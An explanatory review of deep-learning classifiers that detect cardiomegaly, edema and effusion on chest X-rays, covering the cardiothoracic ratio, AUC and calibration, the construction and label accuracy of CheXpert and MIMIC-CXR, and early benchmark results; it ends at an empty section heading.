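# Deep-learning classifiers for heart conditions on chest X-rays: benchmark accuracy and performance at new hospitals

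## The heart on a chest X-ray and how a classifier is scored

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat image of the shadows that the heart, lungs, ribs and great vessels cast on a detector when X-rays pass through the chest. It is the most common imaging examination in the world. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained deep-learning classifiers, programs fitted to large numbers of labeled examples, to recognize abnormalities in these images. Many were trained on public collections, especially CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston. They score well on signs of heart disease when tested on new images from the same collection, but often score lower on images from other hospitals. Interpreting these scores requires understanding what a radiograph can show of the heart and what the scores measure.

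### Cardiac signs on a frontal radiograph

A chest X-ray is a still image, so it cannot show how strongly the heart pumps. The heart's muscle, valves and blood appear together as one pale shape. Doctors therefore assess the heart indirectly, from the size of that shape and from fluid around the heart or in the lungs.

Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart shadow. High blood pressure, faulty valves, coronary disease and diseases of the heart muscle can all produce it. Fluid in the sac around the heart can too, and *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać, 2021) describes this as hard to tell from true enlargement. Cardiomegaly is therefore a sign, and the diagnosis has to come from another source, usually echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart).

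Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lung tissue. When the left side of the heart fails, pressure rises in the veins that drain the lungs. *Diagnosing Lung Abnormalities Related to Heart Failure* (Siwik, Apanasiewicz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this changes the image. The vessels of the upper lungs swell first. Fluid then seeps into the partitions between the lung's small compartments and appears as short lines near the lung's outer edge. If the pressure keeps rising, the air sacs flood and white patches appear around the center of the chest, occasionally in the shape of a bat's wings. *Pulmonary edema* (Dias, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes, including kidney failure, inflammatory lung injury, seizures, near-drowning and high altitude.

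Fluid can also collect between the lung and the chest wall (a pleural effusion). One review that Siwik and colleagues cite found effusions in 46% of 3,245 patients with acutely worsening heart failure, but cancer and pneumonia can also cause them.

The mediastinum is the compartment between the lungs that holds the heart and the great vessels. When it looks too wide, doctors worry about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. *Clinical and Radiological Features of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that 143 patients with a dissection near the heart, 88.8% of the group, had a widened mediastinum on X-ray. Inferring dissection from widening is much less reliable. *Mediastinal lipomatosis as a cause of low voltage complexes on electrocardiogram* describes a woman with severe obesity whose mediastinum was widened by harmless fat.

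A normal chest X-ray does little to rule out heart failure. *Assessment of prescriber adherence to guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*, a study from a hospital in Jimma, Ethiopia, reports that 79 of the 193 heart-failure patients who had a chest X-ray had a normal one. A classifier that matched the radiologist perfectly would also label those 79 X-rays normal.

### The cardiothoracic ratio

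Radiologists often judge heart size by eye. They can also measure it with the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest horizontal width of the heart shadow divided by the greatest inner width of the rib cage. A heart 14 cm across in a chest 30 cm across has a ratio of 0.47. The measure dates from 1919. Truszkiewicz and colleagues give 0.42 to 0.50 as the normal range and say that a ratio above 0.50 suggests cardiomegaly.

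That cut-off assumes a PA (posterior to anterior) view, in which the patient usually stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from the back. Patients too ill to stand get an AP view, often in bed, with the beam entering from the front. The heart lies toward the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The X-ray tube is also closer, which increases the magnification. Truszkiewicz and colleagues mention a proposal to raise the cut-off to 0.55 for AP films, but they advise against relying on the ratio in that view. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes a use case for AI software that computes the plain ratio on PA films and a "modified" one on AP films.

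Shallow breathing distorts the ratio in the same direction, because the chest narrows and the heart shadow broadens as the lungs empty. According to *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*, at least ten ribs should be visible at the back through the aerated lung after a good breath in. The patients most likely to have an AP film are also the most likely to have a poor breath on it, because they are often too sick to breathe in deeply.

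Body shape matters as well. Among intensive-care patients with chronic obstructive lung disease, *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Cardiometabolic Profile of Patients* found that the ratio tended to rise with body mass index (a correlation of 0.40). This is probably partly because obesity strains and enlarges the heart, and partly because abdominal fat pushes up the diaphragm and tips the heart onto its side, which makes it look wider. The correlation doesn't show how much each contributes.

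The cardiothoracic ratio can vary with the method used to measure it. Belde, Kettner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio*, found eight methods in 38 studies and tried five of them on the films of ten patients. One patient's ratio was 0.44 by one method and 0.52 by another, so the same film was normal by the first and abnormal by the second. Ten patients are too few to show how often this happens.

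Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, compared the ratio on PA films with cardiac MRI in 309 patients. With a cut-off of 51%, the ratio missed 69 of the 148 patients whose left ventricle was enlarged on MRI and wrongly flagged 36 of the 161 whose left ventricle was not. Two radiologists measuring the same films agreed closely, so careless measurement does not explain these errors. The group concluded that a ratio above 55% probably means enlargement, one below 45% probably means a normal size, and values in between should not guide decisions. The patients came from a specialist heart and chest center where only 8% had normal scans, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, because the ratio tracks heart size only weakly, a "cardiomegaly" label is limited evidence of an enlarged heart, even when a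 program predicts the label accurately.

### From an image to a list of probabilities

Software can compute the ratio directly. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* describes a system in which one network outlines the heart and lungs, and a short program measures the width of each outline in pixels and divides the heart's width by the lungs' width. Most classifiers in the research literature learn to predict labels directly from pixels, without measuring the ratio or being given the heart's location.

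In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described a method that later work largely kept. They shrank each radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels, standardized its brightness values, and passed it through a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide across the image. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to combinations of these. They started with a version of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, that had already been trained to classify everyday photographs.

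The last layer produces one raw number z for each of the 14 findings. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.50, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Each finding gets its own sigmoid, so the 14 outputs need not add up to 1. The classifier is therefore "multi-label", meaning that one film can score high for more than one finding, such as both cardiomegaly and effusion.

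Training adjusts the network's millions of internal weights to reduce a penalty, the binary cross-entropy loss. For a finding with label y (1 if present, 0 if absent) and predicted probability p, the penalty is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and the total for an image is the sum over all 14 findings. If the heart is enlarged and the network outputs 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. If it outputs 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30. Confident mistakes cost far more than hesitant ones, and the training procedure nudges the weights, one small batch of images at a time, toward lower cost.

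Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, used the same network with 320 × 320 images, and took the highest probability when a patient had more than one view. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, still shrank images to 224 × 224 and trained with binary cross-entropy, though six of their eight models were foundation models, which are pretrained on far larger collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that shrinking images can hide small nodules and fine markings in the lung. It may also obscure the thin lines of early edema, though the heart's outline remains easy to see.

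### Ten radiographs, scored

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which the program marks a finding as present. Sensitivity is the share of people with the finding whom the program flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program does not flag. Both depend on the reference standard, the method used to determine who has the finding.

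Take ten invented radiographs, four with an enlarged heart and six without, in order of a classifier's score for cardiomegaly.

| Film | Score | Heart enlarged? | Normal hearts with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | yes | 6 |
| B | 0.81 | yes | 6 |
| C | 0.73 | no | |
| D | 0.64 | yes | 5 |
| E | 0.55 | no | |
| F | 0.41 | no | |
| G | 0.38 | yes | 3 |
| H | 0.30 | no | |
| I | 0.17 | no | |
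| J | 0.06 | no | |

Pairing each enlarged heart with each normal one gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The enlarged heart has the higher score in 20 of them (6 + 6 + 5 + 3), so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and coin-flipping gives 0.5 on average. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across a range of thresholds, as the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* explains. The area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. Many papers write AUROC instead of AUC.

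Now move the threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0.83 |

The AUC stays the same because the ranking of the films has not changed. Which row is best depends on how harmful a missed case would be, and doctors face the same choice when they set a cut-off for a measurement made by hand. *The mediastinal width on supine anteroposterior chest radiographs* (Komagamine, 2018) discusses a study that proposed a width above 87 mm as a sensitive test for aortic dissection and one above 96 mm as a specific test. The lower cut-off caught 81% of dissections, which Komagamine objects is far too few to rule out an emergency.

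If every score is halved, film A drops to 0.46 and film B to about 0.41. The films stay in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.83, as it would be after multiplying the scores by any positive constant. But every score is now below the 0.50 threshold, so the program flags nobody and its sensitivity is zero.

Halving the scores also worsens calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The original ten scores add up to 4.97, so the classifier predicted about five enlarged hearts, and there were four. After halving, it predicts about two and a half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that every study report a calibration plot and the AUC among its core results, because wrong probabilities lead to treating too many people or too few. It also notes that studies report calibration less often than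 discrimination, the ability to rank.

Another common measure is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged films that really show the finding, which doctors call the positive predictive value. The AUPRC can be estimated from the first table by calculating the precision at each enlarged heart, counting that film and all those above it, and averaging the results. The precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.83, equal to the AUC here by coincidence. If normal hearts were ten times as common, with ten copies of each normal film in the pile, the AUPRC would fall to 0.59 while the AUC stayed the same.

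Researchers disagree about how useful the AUPRC is. Rafferty and Rajan find it more informative than the AUC for rare findings, where a high AUC can coexist with many false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* advises against replacing the AUC with the AUPRC for clinical tools, since the AUPRC ignores true negatives, the healthy people the program correctly did not flag. A more basic problem in comparing hospitals is that the AUPRC can drop by more than a quarter merely because the disease is rarer, as the copied films show.

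### Internal tests, external validation and dataset shift

Developers normally divide their images into a training set, from which the network learns, a validation set, used to monitor that learning, and a test set, held back until the end. Careful teams keep all of a patient's images in the same set. Scoring the network on the test set is an internal test. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that even this score becomes too optimistic when a team reuses the same test set over many rounds of development. External validation means testing on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, and is unrelated to the validation set. Ideally, it uses the threshold the developers chose on their own data.

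Dataset shift is any difference between training and test data that can make a model perform worse. In population shift, the patients differ. Inácio and colleagues trained a model on adults, and its AUC was about 0.92 in adults but about 0.78 in children. Acquisition shift comes from different scanners or techniques, such as more AP films. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, and annotation shift is a change in how people or software assign the labels. In manifestation shift, which *RadEdit* (2023) also defines, the disease alters the anatomy differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that adjusting a model's output probabilities can often correct for a pure change in prevalence, but can make matters much worse if the real change was in the scanner.

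## How CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR were built and how accurate their labels are

Training a classifier takes hundreds of thousands of labeled radiographs, far more than radiologists could label by hand in a reasonable time. But hospitals already hold a written report for most films. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR used software to extract findings from those reports and attached the results to the images as labels. For all but a few hundred studies, nobody checked these report-mined labels against the images.

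### Two hospitals and their patients

CheXpert contains 224,316 frontal and lateral (side) radiographs of 65,240 patients. Irvin and colleagues gathered them from inpatient and outpatient examinations performed at Stanford Hospital in California from October 2002 to July 2017. The training set has about 188,000 studies, each consisting of one examination with a single written report and one or more images.

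*CheXpert Plus* (2024) describes a later release that adds the reports, patient demographics, and the images in DICOM, the hospital format that stores technical details alongside the pixels. The team masked almost a million pieces of identifying text in the reports before releasing them. The release has 223,462 pairs of images and reports from 64,725 patients, slightly fewer than in the original, according to the *CheXpert Plus* page of Stanford AIMI, the university's center for AI in medicine and imaging. The center also published patients' self-reported race in *CheXpert Demo Data* after researchers found that networks could predict race from the images. It offers its collections free for non-commercial research.

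MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, taken at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. MIMIC's own documentation describes the patients as people who came to the emergency department, as do Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025) in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*. However, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), which tests an AI system for reading chest X-rays, describes them as intensive-care patients, and so do Rafferty and Rajan.

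To build the database described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) first listed everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department during the collection period. They then gathered all the chest X-rays those patients had in any department of the hospital during that period, including intensive care. A patient who spent three weeks in intensive care might therefore contribute twenty studies, compared with one from a patient who came in with a cough and went home.

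The mix of views fits this account. About 66% of the images come from examinations with a PA and a lateral view, and 33% from portable AP examinations. A collection drawn only from intensive care would have few PA films, because those patients can rarely stand for one.

MIMIC-CXR's patient count is 65,379 in the 2019 paper and 64,588 in the documentation. Some older papers quote 371,920 images, the figure for the first release in PhysioNet's *MIMIC-CXR Database* (2019). PhysioNet, the website that hosts the data, gives free access to researchers who complete a course on research with human subjects. They must also agree to publish their code and not to share the data or try to identify anyone.

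A companion version of MIMIC-CXR has smaller image files and ready-made labels. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) converted the DICOM images to JPEG and adjusted the contrast so that every shade of gray is about equally common. They also defined a fixed split by patient, with 222,758 studies for training, 1,808 for validation and 3,269 for testing.

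Three other collections appear often in this field, mostly as extra training data or as external test sets.

| Collection | Source | Images | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 frontal films of 30,805 patients | Software reading the reports, which are not public |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,868, several views | Spanish reports: people reviewed 27%, and a neural network labeled the rest |
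| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Vietnam | 18,000 frontal films | Radiologists reading the images |

VinDr-CXR is much smaller than the others because its labels required radiologists' time.

### What the 14 labels mean

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use the same 14 labels. Irvin and colleagues chose them after a radiologist reviewed 1,000 Stanford reports, looking for findings that were common and clinically important. The table gives each label's meaning and the share of studies in which the software marked it as present.

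| Label | Meaning | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | None of the abnormalities below | 9% | 33% |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Widened outline of the heart and mediastinum | 5% | 3% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 12% | 17% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue | 26% | 12% |
| Pleural Effusion | Fluid between lung and chest wall | 40% | 23% |
| Pleural Other | Other abnormality of the lung's lining, such as thickening | 1% | 1% |
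| Lung Opacity | An abnormally white area in the lung | 49% | 22% |
| Lung Lesion | A nodule or mass | 4% | 3% |
| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid or other material | 7% | 5% |
| Pneumonia | Suspected lung infection | 2% | 7% |
| Atelectasis | Collapsed lung tissue | 16% | 20% |
| Pneumothorax | Air between lung and chest wall | 9% | 4% |
| Fracture | Broken bone | 4% | 2% |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers and similar | 56% | 29% |

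Support devices are about twice as common in CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, as in MIMIC-CXR, and normal studies are much rarer. By these measures, MIMIC-CXR has the healthier patients, even though it is supposedly an intensive-care collection. Differences in how the two hospitals write reports could explain some of the gap.

A "cardiomegaly" label means that the radiologist described the heart as enlarged. The software can use the cardiothoracic ratio only if the radiologist mentioned it, and it treats a judgment by eye the same as a measurement. "Enlarged cardiomediastinum" covers the combined outline of the heart and the compartment around it. An enlarged heart is one of several things that can widen that outline.

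The two labels overlap, and which labels a study gets depends on small differences in the report's wording. In an example from Irvin and colleagues, "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" produces a negative label for enlarged cardiomediastinum but no label for cardiomegaly, although a normal outline implies a normal-sized heart. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a report that calls the cardiac contours unremarkable produces a negative label for both.

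### How the labeler reads a report

The CheXpert labeler is a program made of hand-written rules. Consider this invented report:

"Cardiomegaly. Possible mild pulmonary edema. Small left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

First, the program searches for mentions of findings by comparing the text with a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled, including synonyms and abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax. Here it finds five mentions of four findings.

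Next, the program classifies each mention by analyzing the grammar of the sentence and applying rules in a fixed order. It checks first for uncertainty, then for negation, then for further kinds of uncertainty, and labels the mention positive if no rule matches. The order matters for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which a negation rule would label negative because it contains "exclude pneumothorax" if the program did not first match "cannot exclude" and label the mention uncertain.

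Finally, the program combines the mentions of each finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative.

| Finding | Mentions | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | positive | 1 (present) |
| Edema | uncertain ("possible") | −1 (uncertain) |
| Pleural Effusion | positive (left), negative (right) | 1 (present) |
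| Pneumothorax | negative | 0 (absent) |
| Fracture, Lung Lesion and others | none | blank |

If the radiologist had written "heart size is stable" instead of "cardiomegaly", the label would have been uncertain, because a heart that has not changed in size since the last film could be normal or enlarged.

Counting blank labels as negative can introduce errors, because a blank means only that the software found no mention of the condition. Irvin and colleagues must have done this in CheXpert, since their counts of positive, negative and uncertain studies add up to the whole training set. In MIMIC-CXR's training set, the software found cardiomegaly present in 39,094 studies, explicitly absent in only 15,860, and not mentioned in roughly 70%. Most of the hearts in that last group are probably normal. But a radiologist asked about pneumonia may not mention a slightly large heart, and if blanks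 are counted as negative, that film is labeled normal.

Some labels are also blank because the labeler usually reads only part of the report. At Stanford it reads only the Impression, the short summary at the end. In MIMIC-CXR it reads the Impression in the 83% of reports that have one, and otherwise reads the longer Findings section or the last section of the report. Rafferty and Rajan reprint a Boston report in which the radiologist describes heart size under Findings, while the Impression is one line about pneumonia. If a report like this described an enlarged heart only under Findings, the labels would not record it.

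### Five ways to handle an uncertain label

The loss function described earlier requires a label of 0 or 1 for each finding. In CheXpert's training set, 6,597 studies are labeled uncertain for cardiomegaly and 23,002 are labeled positive, so counting the uncertain studies as positive would increase the number of positive studies by 29%. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, uncertain studies (10,148) outnumber positive ones (9,020).

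Irvin and colleagues trained the same network with five policies and scored each on 200 studies that radiologists had labeled from the images.

| Policy | Treatment of an uncertain label | AUC for cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Leave that finding out of the loss for that study | 0.828 |
| Zeros | Count it as absent | 0.840 |
| Ones | Count it as present | 0.832 |
| Self-training | Replace it with the probability predicted by a first model, trained with "ignore" | 0.831 |
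| Third class | Teach the network to predict "uncertain" as a separate answer | 0.854 |

Under the third-class policy, the network produces three probabilities that add up to 1. To score an X-ray, the team dropped the "uncertain" probability and rescaled the other two to add up to 1. If the network gives 0.2 to negative, 0.3 to positive and 0.5 to uncertain, the final probability of cardiomegaly is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.6.

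The third-class policy did significantly better than "ignore" for cardiomegaly. Irvin and colleagues suggest this is because many of the uncertain cases are borderline, with reports such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". Ignoring these cases removes the hardest examples from training, and labeling them 0 or 1 trains the network on a distinction that the radiologist did not make.

The advantage is small, though, and with 200 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the best policy runs from 0.800 to 0.909. The team also used these studies to pick the best snapshots of each network during training, which inflates all five scores and may exaggerate the differences between them. No single policy suits every finding. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as present clearly beat counting them as absent (0.858 against 0.811), probably because radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually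 think it is there. For edema and pleural effusion, the best policy was not significantly better than the worst.

### The films that radiologists labeled

CheXpert's validation set has 200 studies from 200 patients. Three radiologists looked at the images independently and rated each finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent. The CheXpert team counted the first two ratings as positive and the last two as negative, then took the majority vote.

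The test set has 500 studies from 500 other patients. Eight radiologists rated it by the same method. The majority vote of five of them is the reference standard, and the ratings of the other three are used to compare human performance with the model's. The competition that used this test set has closed, and Irvin and colleagues have made the test set's labels public.

These labels are much better evidence than report-mined ones, but they are still radiologists' opinions of an image. The radiologists had no patient history or earlier films, and no echocardiogram confirmed whether a heart was enlarged. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)*, the Radiological Society of North America's description of their ratings, reports that agreement exceeded 90% for pneumothorax and support devices but was low for pneumonia and consolidation.

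For MIMIC-CXR, one radiologist with eight years' experience labeled 687 reports by hand but did not label the images. The test set contains all 3,269 studies from the 293 patients behind those reports, so software supplied the labels for most of it. Because the team picked reports to cover rare findings, 89% of the test studies have a finding, compared with 77% of the training studies. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024) added the radiologist's labels to the public release.

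### Checking the labeler against people who read the report

A label extracted from a report can be wrong because the software misread the report or because the report describes the image poorly. Comparing the software's output with a person's reading of the same report measures only the first kind of error.

Irvin and colleagues made this comparison on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled, settling disagreements by discussion. The Boston team made it on its 687 reports. Both used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect labeler and is low if either one is low.

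| Task | F1, Stanford reports | F1, Boston reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding any mention of cardiomegaly | 0.973 | 0.859 |
| Recognizing that cardiomegaly is absent | 0.909 | 0.781 |
| Recognizing that cardiomegaly is uncertain | 0.727 | none correct |
| Finding any mention of enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.935 | 0.462 |
| Finding any mention of edema | 0.993 | 0.888 |
| Finding any mention of pleural effusion | 0.996 | 0.973 |

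The labeler did very well on Stanford reports, and far better than the software behind ChestX-ray14, which scored 0.647 on mentions of cardiomegaly and zero on recognizing its absence. It did noticeably worse on the Boston reports. Based on the published precision and recall, it flagged about 112 of those reports for enlarged cardiomediastinum, but only 42 of them mentioned the finding. The radiologist judged cardiomegaly uncertain in 14 reports, and the labeler identified none of them.

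The comparison between hospitals is not quite fair, since the Boston sample over-represents rare findings and had a single reader. Still, one would expect the labeler to be less accurate in Boston, which is an external hospital for it: Stanford radiologists helped write its phrase list, and the team developed its rules on Stanford reports. Because of this drop, "uncertain cardiomegaly" may be a usable category in CheXpert but is close to noise in MIMIC-CXR, and a policy for handling uncertain labels that was tuned on CheXpert may not work on MIMIC-CXR.

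Later labelers replaced hand-written rules with language models. Smit, Jain and colleagues built CheXbert in 2020 by training a model to imitate the CheXpert labeler and then refining it on reports that radiologists had labeled. General-purpose language models can now label reports from written instructions alone. Such tools should handle negation and unusual phrasing better than fixed rules do, but they still can't identify an enlarged heart that the radiologist didn't mention in the report.

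VisualCheXbert, which the same group published in 2021, addresses that second kind of error. It is trained on the output of an image classifier to predict from the report what a radiologist would see in the image. A description of fluid in the lungs, for example, could raise the predicted chance of an enlarged heart even if the report does not mention the heart. Because the labels depend partly on another classifier's guesses, their value for testing classifiers is doubtful.

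### Checking the labels against people who read the image

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to look at 120 films from each collection, 20 for each of six labels, and say whether they agreed with the label. For cardiomegaly the results were:

| Collection | First radiologist agreed | Second radiologist agreed |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| CheXpert | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

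Cardiomegaly was among the most reliable labels in MIMIC-CXR. In CheXpert, one of the two radiologists disagreed with half of the positive cardiomegaly labels. Across all six labels, agreement was between 49% and 59%.

Twenty films is a very small sample. If a radiologist agrees with the labels on 10 of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the films, so some of the apparent labeling error is ordinary disagreement between readers. The overall figures probably make the labels look less accurate than they are, because Rafferty and Rajan treated CheXpert's "lung lesion" label as "lung cancer", which made a harmless nodule correctly labeled as a lesion look like an error. That category had some of the lowest agreement.

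The 20 cardiomegaly films all had a positive label, so they can be used to measure the label's precision but not how many enlarged hearts it misses. The "no finding" films suggest that it does miss some. When the radiologists rejected that label, their most common corrections were cardiomegaly and pleural effusion.

Rafferty and Rajan checked the written reports to find the source of the errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the label on 70 films, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of them. The pattern was similar in MIMIC-CXR, although the published categories there add up to 74 films instead of the stated 71. They conclude that most of the errors came from the labeling software misreading accurate reports. In one of their examples, the software marked pneumonia as present when the original report read "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

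This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect F1 scores on Stanford reports. Part of the explanation may be that F1 for mentions measures whether the labeler detects that a report discusses the heart, not whether the final label is right. But negation scores were also high, at least for cardiomegaly. Rafferty and Rajan also used only PA films, whereas Irvin and colleagues sampled reports at random. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why a labeler that scored so well would be wrong half the time. With 20 films per label, chance could explain much of the discrepancy, and a larger audit of cardiomegaly alone would be more informative than either result.

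Irvin and colleagues also compared the report-mined labels of the 500 test studies with the majority vote of five radiologists who read the images. Because uncertain labels have no fixed value, they calculated a best case, in which every uncertain label is right, and a worst case, in which every one is wrong. For most of the five findings they examined, the best case was about as accurate as an individual radiologist. This result is much more favorable than the audit's, but it is an upper limit.

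### How wrong labels change a measured AUC

Label errors in a test set can push the AUC in either direction. If the errors have nothing to do with how the film looks, they pull it toward 0.5. Suppose that a share a of the films labeled positive are really negative, and a share b of those labeled negative are really positive. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

This follows from the definition of the AUC as the share of positive-negative pairs that the classifier orders correctly. A wrong label sometimes pairs two films of the same kind, which the classifier can order only by chance, and occasionally reverses the labels of a true positive-negative pair. If the true AUC is 0.90, and 20% of the positive labels and 5% of the negative labels are wrong, the measured AUC is 0.5 + (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) × (0.90 − 0.5), or 0.80.

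Real label errors are rarely that random. In the ten invented films from earlier, films A, B, D and G show enlarged hearts, and the classifier's AUC is 0.83. Each row below changes one label and keeps the classifier's scores the same.

| Change to the labels | Correctly ordered pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 24 | 0.83 |
| Film A (score 0.92), enlarged, labeled normal | 14 of 21 | 0.67 |
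| Film G (score 0.38), enlarged, labeled normal | 20 of 21 | 0.95 |
| Film C (score 0.73), normal, labeled enlarged | 23 of 25 | 0.92 |

Missing the obvious enlarged heart on film A when labeling makes the classifier look worse, but missing the one on film G makes it look better because the classifier had trouble detecting it. Radiologists are more likely to leave a slight enlargement out of a report than a massive one, so errors like the one on film G are probably common. The hardest positive cases are then counted as negative, and the classifier is scored as correct when it overlooks them.

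The last row shows a different problem, in which the labeler makes the same kind of mistake in the training and test data. A network can learn to reproduce the mistake and score higher on the test for doing so. For instance, radiologists may more readily call the heart enlarged on bedside AP films, which magnify it. A network that gives every AP film a higher score would then rise in the rankings without being any better at detecting enlarged hearts. An internal test with report-mined labels cannot detect this, because the training and test labels come from the same software and the same radiologists.

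### The case for training on noisy labels

Many researchers accept that report-mined labels contain errors and still use them for training. They argue that training labels can sometimes be wrong, provided that the errors are roughly random and a clean test set is available to check the result.

The mathematics supports them in the simple case. Suppose the software marks 90% of truly enlarged hearts as enlarged and wrongly marks 5% of normal ones. If the true probability of enlargement for a given film is p, the probability that its label is positive is

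0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

A network with enough data will learn the probability that the software marks a film as showing an enlarged heart. A film with a true probability of 0.2 gets 0.22, and one with 0.8 gets 0.73. The scores are less well calibrated, but the order of the films and the AUC do not change as long as the software is more likely to mark an enlarged heart than a normal one. With noisier labels, the network needs more films to learn the ranking well, which is an argument for very large collections.

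CheXpert's test set offers some evidence that this works in practice. Irvin and colleagues trained their model on report-mined labels and compared it with the best case for those labels, using the majority vote of a panel of radiologists as the standard. The labels were no better than the model, and in some cases worse, for four of the five findings, including cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion. They could do better only for atelectasis. The network seems to have averaged out at least some of the errors in its training data. Irvin and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the labels, since the radiologists who wrote the original reports were not trying to list every finding, whereas the panel was. Even Rafferty and Rajan, who strongly criticize these labels as a clinical standard, consider them good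 enough for training.

The argument is weaker where errors follow a pattern. If radiologists regularly leave slight enlargement out of the Impression, the network trains on thousands of slightly enlarged hearts labeled as normal, and more data of the same kind only reinforces the error. An accurately labeled test set can reveal the error but can't correct it. CheXpert has 500 studies that can be used for this check, but for a model trained and tested entirely within MIMIC-CXR, the best labels available come from one radiologist who read the reports.

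## Benchmark results for cardiac findings

Most published AUCs for cardiac findings come from internal tests that compare model predictions with labels extracted from radiology reports or assigned by a panel of radiologists. Since late 2017, leading models have mostly scored between 0.84 and 0.97 for cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion. Enlarged cardiomediastinum is much harder to detect, with AUCs of about 0.70.

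### ChestX-ray14 in 2017

In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released the NIH collection with eight labels and soon extended it to fourteen. They tested four networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The best, a ResNet-50, reached an AUC of 0.81 for cardiomegaly on both versions (later papers quote 0.807).

Much of that score came from a change to the loss function. Only 1,010 of the 108,948 X-rays in the first version had a cardiomegaly label, so a network could keep its loss low by classifying almost every heart as normal. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on positive labels by the total number of labels in the batch divided by the number of positive ones. If 5 labels in 100 are positive, the loss on each positive label is multiplied by 20 and the loss on each negative label by about 1. This raised the AUC for cardiomegaly from 0.73 to 0.81 but barely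 changed the AUC for effusion.

Later that year, CheXNet reached AUCs of 0.925 for cardiomegaly, 0.888 for edema and 0.864 for effusion. An earlier 2017 model by Yao and colleagues had already achieved most of the improvement, with AUCs that Rajpurkar and colleagues list as 0.904, 0.882 and 0.859. Rajpurkar's team published no confidence intervals for these AUCs and drew its own random test set.

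"Radiologist-level" in CheXNet's title refers only to pneumonia, and nobody compared the model with radiologists on cardiac findings. On 420 chest X-rays, CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435 for pneumonia. Four radiologists averaged 0.387, though one scored 0.442.

### The 2019 comparison with three radiologists

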